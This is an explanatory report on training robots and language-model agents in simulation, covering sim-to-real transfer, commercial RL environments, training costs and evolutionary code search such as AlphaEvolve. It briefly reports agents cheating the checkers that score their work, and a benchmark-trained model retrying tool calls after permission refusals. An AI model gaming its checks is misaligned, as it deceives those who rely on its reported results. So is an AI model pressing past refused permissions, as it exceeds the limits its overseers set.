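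But wider ranges don't always help. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared four widths on 18 simulated tasks with three learning algorithms. In the narrowest setting, friction varied between 0.7 and 1.3 times its normal value, and in the widest between 0.3 and 2 times. They then tested the agents under changed physics. The wider ranges included all the test conditions, yet agents trained on them often did no better than those trained on narrower ones, and sometimes did worse. A wide range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for any one condition. All the tests were in simulation, so the best width for a real robot could be different.

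### Measuring the real world

*System identification* takes the opposite approach and adjusts the simulator until it matches reality. Zhang, Achenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Dynamics Gap through Self-Directed Robotic Interaction*, had a language-model agent do this for a pool table:

1. The agent builds a simulated table from camera images and guesses properties such as friction and the bounciness of the cushions.
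2. It plays a shot on the real table and tracks the balls by camera.
3. It replays the shot in many simulations with different properties, and keeps adjusting the properties to bring the simulated paths closer to the recorded ones.
4. It picks new shots that test whatever the simulation predicts worst, and repeats the process.

The third step uses an evolution strategy to search over candidate simulators rather than agents, and scores each one on how well it matches reality.

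In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues used a second simulator with hidden physics as the "real" table. After 30 shots, the agent's model predicted ball positions with an average error of 0.91 cm, compared with 3.20 cm for the best alternative method and 3.25 cm for the default settings. Part of the advantage may come from a better starting point, since the agent began with its own guesses and the alternatives began with the defaults.

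Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a small real pool table, where slight flaws in the balls and surface were hard to reconstruct. Adjusting a simulator's parameters can't account for effects that those parameters don't represent.

### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI took randomisation much further in 2019, when it trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solving program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network learned by reinforcement learning how to move the fingers. The simulator started with fixed physics. The software then widened the range of a property, such as cube size or surface friction, when the network did well at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the network did badly there. OpenAI called this automatic domain randomisation.

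Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. On the real hand, the agent solved scrambles that take 15 face turns to undo in 60 per cent of attempts, and the hardest scrambles, which take 26, in 20 per cent. Each figure comes from only ten attempts. If every turn were equally likely to succeed, a 20 per cent success rate over 26 turns would mean that each turn worked about 94 per cent of the time. The hand showed impressive dexterity, though it dropped the cube or got stuck in most attempts at the hardest scrambles.

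The randomisation clearly helped. With hand-set ranges, the agent averaged only about two moves in a row. The network also had a memory, and in simulated tests it recovered after the researchers changed the physics partway through an attempt. It had apparently learned to work out the properties of its current world while handling the cube. This is a small example of the quick learner that Clune wants an outer loop to produce.

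### Walking in fifteen minutes

Training a robot to walk now takes far less time. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained agents for two models of humanoid robot on a single gaming graphics card. The training took 15 minutes, but the agents did much more simulated walking than that because thousands of simulated robots practised at once.

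The simulator varied the terrain, the robots' mass, friction, motor settings and delay, and pushed the robots every few seconds. Earlier projects often used more than twenty reward terms to get a natural walk, while Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. The agents earned reward for matching a commanded speed, lifting their feet and staying upright, and lost some for crossing their feet or moving jerkily. With four larger chips, the team also trained an agent to control a real humanoid through a dance of more than two minutes. The evidence from the real robots is mostly demonstrations, so we can't tell from it how often the agents fall.

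Fast training is useful partly because the simulator is never right the first time. Engineers run an agent on the robot, see what went wrong, correct the simulator and train again. If each round takes minutes instead of a day, they can make many more corrections.

Walking transfers to real robots better than handling objects does, for several reasons. As and colleagues point out that simulators are more accurate for walking than for tasks that involve complicated contact or vision. The manufacturer knows the robot's dimensions and weight, and the robot mostly touches the world with its feet. A gripper must handle objects that nobody has weighed or measured. A walking agent can also rely on joint and balance sensors, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic pictures.

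Walking also tolerates small errors better than grasping does. A robot whose foot lands two centimetres off can correct the error with its next step and usually still earn the rest of the reward, but a gripper that closes two centimetres too high lifts nothing and may knock the object out of reach. Training in simulation already works so well for four-legged robots that As and colleagues had to limit the speeds their robot practised in the simulator so that it would have something left to learn in the real world.

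### Grasping without real practice

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether enough varied simulation can overcome these difficulties. Scripted programs carried out 1.7 million tasks in simulated houses where lighting, textures, friction and camera positions varied randomly. The MolmoBot model then learned to imitate the programs' actions from camera images. It never trained on data from a real robot, though it started from a model already trained on a large collection of images and text.

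The team tested MolmoBot on a real robot arm in four settings, with 120 trials of picking up objects and putting them down somewhere else. It succeeded in 79.2 per cent of them. The strongest competitor, π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of data from real robots, succeeded in 39.2 per cent. This is good evidence that training in simulation alone can be enough for ordinary tasks of this kind.

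The result is weaker evidence that simulated data is better than real data. The team also trained a model with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the simulated data. It did much better than π0 itself, which supports their claim that the data matters, but it reached only 46.5 per cent. The rest of the improvement, to 79.2 per cent, came from using a different model.

MolmoBot did less well at opening doors. A version specialised for the task opened 77.7 per cent of doors in simulation. On real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. The robot had hardware faults during the real trials, so they are weak evidence of the exact size of the gap between simulated and real performance.

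The team also varied the training data. More demonstrations improved grasping on the real robot. More kinds of object improved the simulated score, but the real score soon stopped rising. More simulated houses made little difference to either score. Someone who chose the training data by simulated score alone would therefore have added more kinds of object than helped the real robot.

### Repairs from a few real trials

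When an agent performs poorly on the real robot, researchers can continue training it there. As and colleagues tried this in more than 100 training runs and found that the usual methods can make the agent worse. These methods use a second network to predict future reward. Because this network learned in the simulator, some of its predictions are too high for the real robot. Acting on them leads the agent into unfamiliar situations, where the predictions are even less accurate, and it gradually loses the skill it had.

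The remedy is to let the predictions catch up before the agent changes much. To do this, As and colleagues updated the agent in smaller steps, only once for every 20 updates of the prediction network, and kept older data in the training mix. With these changes, the robot arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training. A person still had to reset the scene after each attempt.

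In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) use real trials to correct the simulator as well. A coding agent based on a language model writes a "toolbox", a library of programs for seeing and moving objects. It first practises in a simulator, where it invents tasks that expose weaknesses in the toolbox and then fixes them. Several copies of this process run side by side and can exchange ideas. The agent then adapts the toolbox to the robot:

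1. The robot attempts the task once.
2. The agent replays the attempt in the simulator and corrects the simulator until the same thing happens there.
3. It writes several possible repairs and tests them in the corrected simulator.
4. It chooses a repair for the next real attempt.

Hu and colleagues measured the value of each stage by using a second simulator in place of the real robot. On tasks that required showing barcodes to a scanner, the toolbox's programs almost always failed at first in the second simulator, despite the practice in the first. One attempt and one repair improved the results sharply, and after five attempts the agent succeeded in 85 per cent of trials. It reached 58 per cent without simulated tests of the repairs, and only 24 per cent without the earlier practice. The practice had therefore taught the agent something useful despite the initial failures.

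On a real two-armed robot, the method succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. It stowed plates in 10 of 10 trials, folded a towel in 8 of 10 and scanned objects in 8 of 10, using about ten minutes of robot time per task. The best competing method, which Hu and colleagues had to reimplement to fit the same budget, succeeded in 3 of 30.

### Whether the gap is closing

An optimist can point to steady progress as evidence that more computing and wider variation will keep closing the gap between simulation and reality. In 2019, an agent needed 13,000 simulated years to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles one time in five. By 2025, a gaming graphics card could train a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes, and in 2026 an agent trained only in simulation outperformed one trained on thousands of hours of real data. More randomised copies made As and colleagues' four-legged robot steadier, and more demonstrations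 improved MolmoBot's grasp.

A sceptic can reply that each success covers a task whose physics engineers could already model well. Contact between feet and the ground is among the easier things to model, as are rigid objects on a table. *MolmoB0T* leaves out soft objects because its simulator can't represent them accurately. An agent that practises folding towels in simulation can't learn about a property of cloth that the simulator lacks, however long it trains.

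The sceptic's account fits the simulation-only results better, but the SimEX result counts against it. SimEX used a crude simulation of a towel, yet the real robot learned to fold one after five attempts. A method that relied on simulation alone succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Randomisation works when engineers know what might vary but not by how much. They need real trials to find out what they have left out, though apparently not many.

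Real trials can't be accelerated, which is manageable for short tasks but a bigger problem for long ones. One robot working continuously could complete ten thousand ten-minute tasks in about ten weeks. Five attempts at a month-long job would take it five months, however fast the simulator is.

### General models that control robots directly

Another approach skips most of the simulated practice and lets a large general model control the robot. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's model to a wheeled robot with two arms and asked it to press a lift button. The model took camera images as input and wrote short programs to move the robot.

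All 12 trials on the real robot succeeded, but only three of them gave the model no extra material. Three successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 37 per cent. The standard was also lenient, because an operator confirmed only that the gripper had touched the button, not pressed it. The three trials took between 7 and 16 minutes.

Simulation helped here by supplying information. The average time fell from 740 seconds to 348 with the simulator's description of the robot's body, and to 371 with a record of one successful simulated attempt, even though that attempt involved a different button in a different lobby. Parts of the record were misleading, and in two trials the robot set off to the left and had to come back.

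*Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders et al., 2026) reports a larger test, with 30 real-world trials across ten tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29 trials. Qwen 3.6, a much smaller open model, succeeded in only five without extra training, but in 29 after the team trained it on 40 simple simulated tasks. Before this training, Qwen usually understood the request, but in a separate simulated test only 36 per cent of its movement commands were correct. Training raised this to 85 per cent and hardly changed its choice of objects and goals.

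The team's training score gave partial credit for approaching, grasping and lifting an object, but made full success worth several times as much, because otherwise the model would learn to earn only the partial credit. An object also had to stay in place for at least half a second to count.

Both models relied heavily on other software to locate objects in three dimensions and calculate how to move the joints. With different software, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 11 of 30 trials. The high scores therefore don't show that a general model can control any robot it is connected to.

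Simulated practice has a clear advantage in speed and cost. The trained Qwen model took 146 seconds and $0.29 per task, while GPT-6 Astra took 397 seconds and $4.87. When Hu and colleagues had a language model choose each movement in their barcode tasks, the robot spent over 50 times as long waiting for the model as it spent moving, and it never finished in time. In Pikus and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra took about 19 seconds per turn, which is acceptable for moving a banana to a bowl but far too slow for a robot that has started to fall.

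## Language-model agents in simulated workplaces

Slow responses matter less in office work than in controlling a robot. AI companies now spend heavily on simulated workplaces, which contain copies of websites, business programs and code repositories. Language-model agents practise office tasks there, and automatic checkers score their attempts. The agents usually learn from the scores by reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, so this improves a single model instead of evolving a population. The method otherwise follows the proposal, including its use of many simulated worlds and its dependence on a score.

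### Building a practice office

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI around the start of 2026. They distinguish an environment from the tasks in it. An environment might be a copy of the Airbnb website with invented listings and working filters. A task is an instruction plus a checker. For example, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the checker would compare the agent's answer with the right one. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task, because setting up another repository takes little work.

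The electronics company Xiaomi describes how it makes such environments in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models. Other language-model agents do most of the building:

1. **Software.** Agents write local imitations of office programs, with the same operations, output formats and error messages. Nothing depends on an outside service, so the whole office can return to its starting state after each attempt.
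2. **Starting state.** A planning agent decides which files and database records the scenario needs, and looks up realistic details on the web. Several agents write the contents in parallel, and a reviewer checks that names, sums and dates agree across documents.
3. **Task.** An agent explores the finished office and writes tasks that suit it, based on a survey of common professional work.
4. **Checker.** A list of yes-or-no items defines success. Ordinary code checks facts such as a value in a database, and a language model judges open-ended content. Some items test whether the agent changed files it should have left alone.
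5. **Trial.** Models of different abilities attempt the task. A reviewing agent compares their work with their scores, then loosens criteria that rejected good work and tightens those that let incomplete work through.

Coding tasks need less imitation, because a repository copied into an isolated container is the same software that programmers use. Xiaomi often starts from a real bug fix, restores the code to its state before the fix, and uses tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. It runs the tests eight times to remove any that give inconsistent results. Agents find ways to cheat the checks on their work, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of an environment.

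Tasks must also be neither too hard nor too easy, as in POET. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one would drop a task once the success rate reached around 70 per cent. Xiaomi makes a group of 16 attempts at each task. At a 2 per cent success rate, only 28 per cent of these groups would contain a success. Groups of 64 would raise that to 73 per cent but require four times as many attempts.

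### The market for environments

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that more than 35 companies sell environments and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, which often cost about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a close copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

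Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes Plato, a San Francisco firm that pays professionals in fields such as accounting and customer support to recreate their own jobs. Plato checks an agent's method as well as its result, including whether the agent followed the rules. Another firm, Halluminate, had nine employees when it raised $30 million in October 2026. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four of the top five American laboratories with closed models are paying customers.

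Wu estimates that the company's environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training. Commercial laboratories face the same problem that stalled AdA, and they pay people to keep making the environments harder.

Environments can also be cheap, and *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average of about $4 for those that coding agents write automatically. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue against saving money this way, because a poor task wastes the computing used to train on it. They expected each attempt at a task to use 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400, compared with the few hundred dollars saved on the task itself.

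The three run Mechanize, which builds expensive tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. It's still sensible, since a researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. But the argument supports high quality rather than high prices, and Xiaomi's pipeline suggests that language models can now do much of the checking that Mechanize recommends giving to full-time experts.

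Environments remain a small part of the budget. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

### Little left to accelerate

A robot simulator can run far faster than real time because both the physics and the robot's network take little computation. Simulating an office also takes little computation, but running the language model that acts in it takes a great deal. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of Xiaomi's models, uses 42 billion of its trillion weights for each token, which takes about 8×10^10 FLOP. A decision by one of the Harvard foraging agents takes about 50,000 FLOP, less than a millionth as much. An office agent may also write thousands of tokens before each action.

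Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for this model. Generating the attempts took 43.8 per cent of the money, updating the model 43.5 per cent and grading 12.7 per cent. The breakdown has no separate item for running the mock software.

In some environments, the agent has to wait for software. Compiling a large program or running its tests can take many minutes, and a simulation can't shorten this because the software already runs as fast as the computer allows. But a simulated office can skip the wait for people, since a simulated client can answer an email at once instead of the next morning.

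Developers can still run many copies of an agent in parallel. For each update, Xiaomi's model attempts 1,568 tasks 16 times each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. Some attempts take far longer than others, so the system pauses unfinished ones when it has enough for an update and resumes them afterwards with the updated model. This keeps the chips busy but doesn't shorten long tasks. If each update had to wait for hour-long attempts, a thousand updates would take six weeks, and with 40-hour attempts they would take four and a half years.

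### The cost of a million attempts

Suppose a laboratory wants a million attempts that each last an hour. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens in that time. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 that Erdil and colleagues used in 2025, each attempt costs $2.70.

In recent robot trials by Pikus and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost about $44 an hour to run and the small Qwen model about $7. Those figures include the cost of reading camera images, so an agent that reads only text might cost less.

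For comparison, a simulated robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour. One chip running a million steps a second could simulate a million such hours in 50 hours, which would cost about $150 at $3 per chip-hour.

| Agent | One hour-long attempt | A million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model at Grok 4's 2025 price | $2.70 | $2.7 million |
| Small Qwen model, 2026 | $7 | $7 million |
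| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | $44 | $44 million |
| Simple robot in a fast physics simulator | $0.00015 | $150 |

The language-model attempts cost roughly 20,000 to 300,000 times as much. Most robot practice also uses much shorter episodes. A million episodes of 1,000 steps each would take the same chip 17 minutes and cost less than a dollar.

A large laboratory can afford a million office attempts, but not the much larger searches that work in cheaper simulations. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents played 458 million games. The same number of hour-long office attempts would cost between $1.2 billion and $20 billion. Evolution strategies with a million variants per update and a thousand updates would need a billion attempts, which would cost between $2.7 billion and $44 billion.

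Language models need far fewer attempts than systems that learn from scratch, because their pretraining already covers basics such as what a spreadsheet is. Xiaomi's timeline covers 30 training updates, or about 750,000 attempts. If that was the whole run, each attempt cost about $3.50, including training and grading, and the 16 attempts at each task cost about $55 in total.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But laboratories want to train their best models on longer tasks, and Erdil and colleagues cite fivefold annual growth in the length of attempts. If both trends continue, the cost of each attempt by the best models will fall slowly or hardly at all.

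### From practice software to real software

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing the differences between practice and real use the way roboticists do. It divides them into differences in observation (what the agent reads), action (the tools it can choose), transition (what happens after it acts) and reward (what counts as doing well).

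A team with some of the same members measured all four parts in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). They took 199 short tasks from existing tests of tool use and disturbed them in 22 ways, each based on a reported software fault or a published study. Most of the 21 models they tested solved between 60 and 75 per cent of the undisturbed tasks.

| Part of the gap | Example of a disturbance | Usual drop in success |
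|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user's request contains typing errors | under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool has the same name as the right one | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | The first use of a tool returns an error | about 30 points |
| Reward | The name of the costlier tool suggests that it is cheap | about 40 points |

Larger models did better on the undisturbed tasks, but their scores often fell just as much when something went wrong. In one model family, the misleading tool descriptions lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 51 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 43.

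Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomisation. They trained a 3-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 disturbed tasks, and compared it with a model trained on clean ones. Success on clean tasks stayed about the same. Misleading descriptions lowered success by 33 points instead of 45, and tool errors lowered it by 23 points instead of 31.5, although the training had included no tool errors.

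The second improvement is more interesting because it involves an unfamiliar kind of problem. After an error, the clean-trained model gave up in 380 cases and made a wrong call in 428, while the new model gave up in 240 and made a wrong call in 462. The new model had mostly learned to keep trying. The errors included refusals of permission, and the test gave full marks for trying the right tool again, but in a real office, an agent that is refused permission should perhaps stop and ask someone.

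Training also helped more when it included the specific disturbance being tested. Success with misleading descriptions rose from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent after training on other disturbances, and to 30.3 per cent when the training included misleading descriptions. As with robots, randomisation works best for variations that the designers have thought of.

An agent has more chances to make errors in a longer task. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) describe a six-step purchase from a supplier, from finding candidates to checking delivery. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53 per cent of the time, and if each works 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds 26 per cent of the time. Ding and Wang, who work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, conclude that companies should make real websites more predictable for agents. Their calculation assumes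 that the agent never retries a failed step. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the 53 per cent would rise to 94. The agent would have to know which steps it can safely repeat, because repeating a search is usually harmless but repeating a payment is not.

The best evidence that practice improves performance comes from coding. During Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and a smaller model rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Xiaomi also ran the test with three *harnesses* (the software around a model that provides its instructions and tools) that it had kept out of training. Average success with these rose from about 50 to 66 per cent, so the gains weren't limited to the harnesses used in training.

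This is good evidence of transfer to other programming work, where the practice material is largely real code, but weaker evidence of transfer to office work. Xiaomi's model also improved on AutomationBench, which tests work across several business programs, but those programs are simulated too. A mock accounting system may lack the odd rules and old mistakes in a real company's books, and another simulated test won't necessarily reveal what is missing.

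Even in simulations, agents are far from reliable at complex office work. Shao reports that Halluminate gave seven leading models 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions, and the best model averaged 51 per cent. In one task, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the deal terms kept changing. Across the test, agents left out required changes, used the wrong method or relied on outdated information.

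### How much more reinforcement learning can add

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is inefficient because it gives a model so little information per token. Learning to predict text provides about 3 bits per token for most of training, while learning from success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and for the longest tasks it may be less than a millionth.

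The average information from a success-or-failure result is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It reaches its maximum of one bit when success and failure are equally likely, and is only 0.14 bits at a success rate of 2 per cent.

Each of Xiaomi's updates uses about three billion tokens and 25,000 pass-or-fail results, which supply at most 25,000 bits of information, or about 3 kilobytes. Thirty updates would supply at most 94 kilobytes, less than a photograph on a phone. Xiaomi gets somewhat more by having a grader compare the quality of successful attempts, but even a complete ranking of 16 attempts contains only about 44 bits, compared with 16 for passes and failures.

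Yet the model's success on DeepSWE rose by 14 points. Sarkar and colleagues' evolution strategies used up to 830,000 bits in a single update, more than Xiaomi's passes and failures would supply in 30 updates, but produced a very poor language model. The number of bits doesn't determine how useful the learning is. A model that already knows how to program may need only a little information to learn which of its habits work. Ord acknowledges that some information is worth much more than the rest, and that the argument may therefore be weaker than it first seems.

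Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning deepens a model's abilities without broadening them. Text prediction taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, but practice on programming may mostly improve programming. Xiaomi's results don't settle this, because the gains it reports are in the kinds of work it trained on. Laboratories buy separate environments for finance and other professions, which fits Ord's guess fairly well. One founder also told Barber and Denain that practice in mathematics doesn't transfer well to other abilities.

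Ord makes a second argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published charts. Giving the o1 model 100 times as much computation to think with raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning training raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much training.

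Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training computation because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as the earlier training on text, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten. Ord wrote in November 2025 that another 10- or 100-fold increase might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, and that further scaling would then require large increases in total computation.

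Epoch AI replied that the data are limited and that better methods can increase the gains from added computation. In one comparison, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in computation, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the gain from each tenfold increase would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

Research from 2026 supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that, within the range tested, more reinforcement learning keeps raising a model's score, but each equal gain requires ten times as much of it. Models that had trained on more text improved faster. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a steady curve of this kind with an S-shaped one that has a ceiling. Both fit the data almost perfectly, and both predict average scores well up to twice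 the computation used. Their predictions are less dependable for coding and planning, and the ceiling would usually appear only far beyond most researchers' budgets. So no one can yet tell from the curves where the gains will stop.

Xiaomi's success doesn't refute Ord's forecast, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of the training. Thirty updates would cover about 100 billion tokens, compared with the 30 trillion the model had already learned from. Each token takes more compute in reinforcement learning, but there was clearly still room for the gains that Ord expected to require little compute. Testing the forecast would require results from a laboratory that has already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for training on text.

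### Simulated customers and colleagues

People are harder to simulate than software, partly because they leave details out of their requests. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, an environment in which agents schedule meetings. The agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the request gave the calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40 per cent when it described the calendar in ordinary words. Real colleagues rarely know the identifier, so if simulated staff always supplied it, the agent's success rate would be more than double what it would be with real colleagues.

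Zhou and colleagues found that typing errors, by contrast, hardly matter. The stronger language models they asked to add errors tended to refuse or to silently correct the text, so they had to use an older model. This hints at a wider difficulty, which is that a model trained to be clear and helpful may not be good at imitating someone who is unclear and unhelpful.

The user's language matters more. Liu and colleagues cite figures in which GPT-5's error rate in using tools rose from 13.5 per cent with English requests to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones, and a Qwen model's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software required English. A simulated workplace with only English-speaking customers would not expose this fault.

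Colleagues also respond to what the agent does. A folder of prepared emails can include a change of mind, as Halluminate's acquisition task does, but it can't include a client who gets annoyed by the agent's third question. The recorded traders in Sarkar and colleagues' stock market can't react to the agent either.

The obvious remedy is to have another language model play the client. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025) reports an objection from a guest named Brown, who gave the example of an agent that entertains a live audience on the streaming site Twitch. Training the agent would require a realistic simulated audience, which would require a model that can already imitate how large numbers of people chat. Real viewers would solve the realism problem, but they can't watch thousands of streams at once or react faster than normal.

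The models Zhou and colleagues tested included three, called MUA-RL, that had trained in conversations with simulated users. Under disturbance, the 8-billion-weight version's success rate was 3 points higher than that of the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The 32-billion version did about as well as its counterpart, and the 14-billion version did 6 points worse. Each task was a single request with no conversation, so the scores don't measure whether the training made the models better at dealing with people. Plato also plans to send agents out on real tasks, where they would at least deal with real customers.

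## Evolving the code of language-model agents

Xiaomi trained its model by changing the weights and then tested it in several harnesses, the software around the model. Researchers can also leave the weights alone and evolve the harness. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness and say the agent evolves if either changes. A harness is ordinary code, so a language model can write the variants that an evolutionary search needs. Such searches test dozens or thousands of candidates rather than billions.

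### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs of many kinds. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few other good programs as inspiration.
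2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with an edit, which lists lines to find and lines to replace them with.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, dropping it early if it does badly.
5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores.

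The archive keeps programs that are good in different ways and spreads them over several partly separate populations, so a program that succeeds early is less likely to crowd out the others.

In mathematics, AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer instead of evolving the answer itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs tend to make large improvements from a random start, and later ones specialise in small adjustments.

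### Why thousands of trials can be enough

Blind mutation rarely improves a program, because a useful change often has several parts that do nothing on their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an improvement needs four new pieces of code and a random edit has a 1 in 30 chance of getting each piece right. All four will appear together about once in 810,000 tries. A language model with a 1 in 3 chance on each piece would need about 81 tries, so a tenfold better chance on each piece makes the search about 10,000 times shorter.

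A language model proposes better code changes than random mutation does, partly because it was trained on code written by people. In one example, it replaced the Adam training method with AdamW, a variant it predicted would work better. It can also use information other than the score, such as an error log, which can identify the exact line that failed. Picking the best of 80 candidates by score provides only about six bits of information.

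Novikov and colleagues did not run blind mutation on the same problems, so their results do not directly measure the saving. They do compare AlphaEvolve, which needs thousands of samples, with its predecessor, FunSearch, which used a small language model and needed millions. Part of that difference comes from AlphaEvolve's longer prompts and larger edits. In further tests, the results got worse when the researchers used only a small model or left the background out of the prompt. The results also got worse without the archive, when the model had to start from the original program every time, so selection contributes something that the model alone does not.

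With fewer candidates, each test can be much longer. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test each candidate. At that rate, testing 5,000 candidates takes 500,000 hours, while testing two million would take 200 million.

This differs greatly from the original idea of a billion agents in a fast simulated world. If each of a billion language-model agents attempted 60 hour-long tasks, one generation would cost about $160 billion at Grok 4's 2025 price. A search that tests a few dozen agents is affordable, but only because the model that writes the edits has already learned from people.

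### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which dates from 1969, takes 49. The new method handles larger matrices by repeatedly splitting them into blocks, and the saving grows with each round of splitting. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, it needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications. The program that found the method came from 15 successive edits.

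Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record.

The engineering results are better evidence about learning in simulation. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a formula for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, and scored each candidate in a simulator built from records of past workloads. The winning formula also did well on recent workloads not used in the search. Google then used it on all its machines, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Conditions favoured the transfer from simulation to real use, because the simulator replayed real jobs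 and the formula could only rank machines already able to run them.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an important step in Gemini's training by 23 per cent on average, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. The system therefore helped produce its own successors slightly faster.

Other groups can now do similar work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems of this kind. It also mentions a later use of AlphaEvolve to prove that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another open system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced in 2026 that AlphaEvolve was generally available to the company's cloud customers.

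### An agent that edits itself

AlphaEvolve improves programs that users supply, but the system that makes the edits does not change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025), the evolving programs are coding agents that edit their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

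The search starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each round works as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance and existing children lower it, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
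4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents get a longer test.
5. Every child that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

A run produced 80 child agents and took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. This gain was almost a third smaller than the gain on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, where the best agent had scored 38 per cent.

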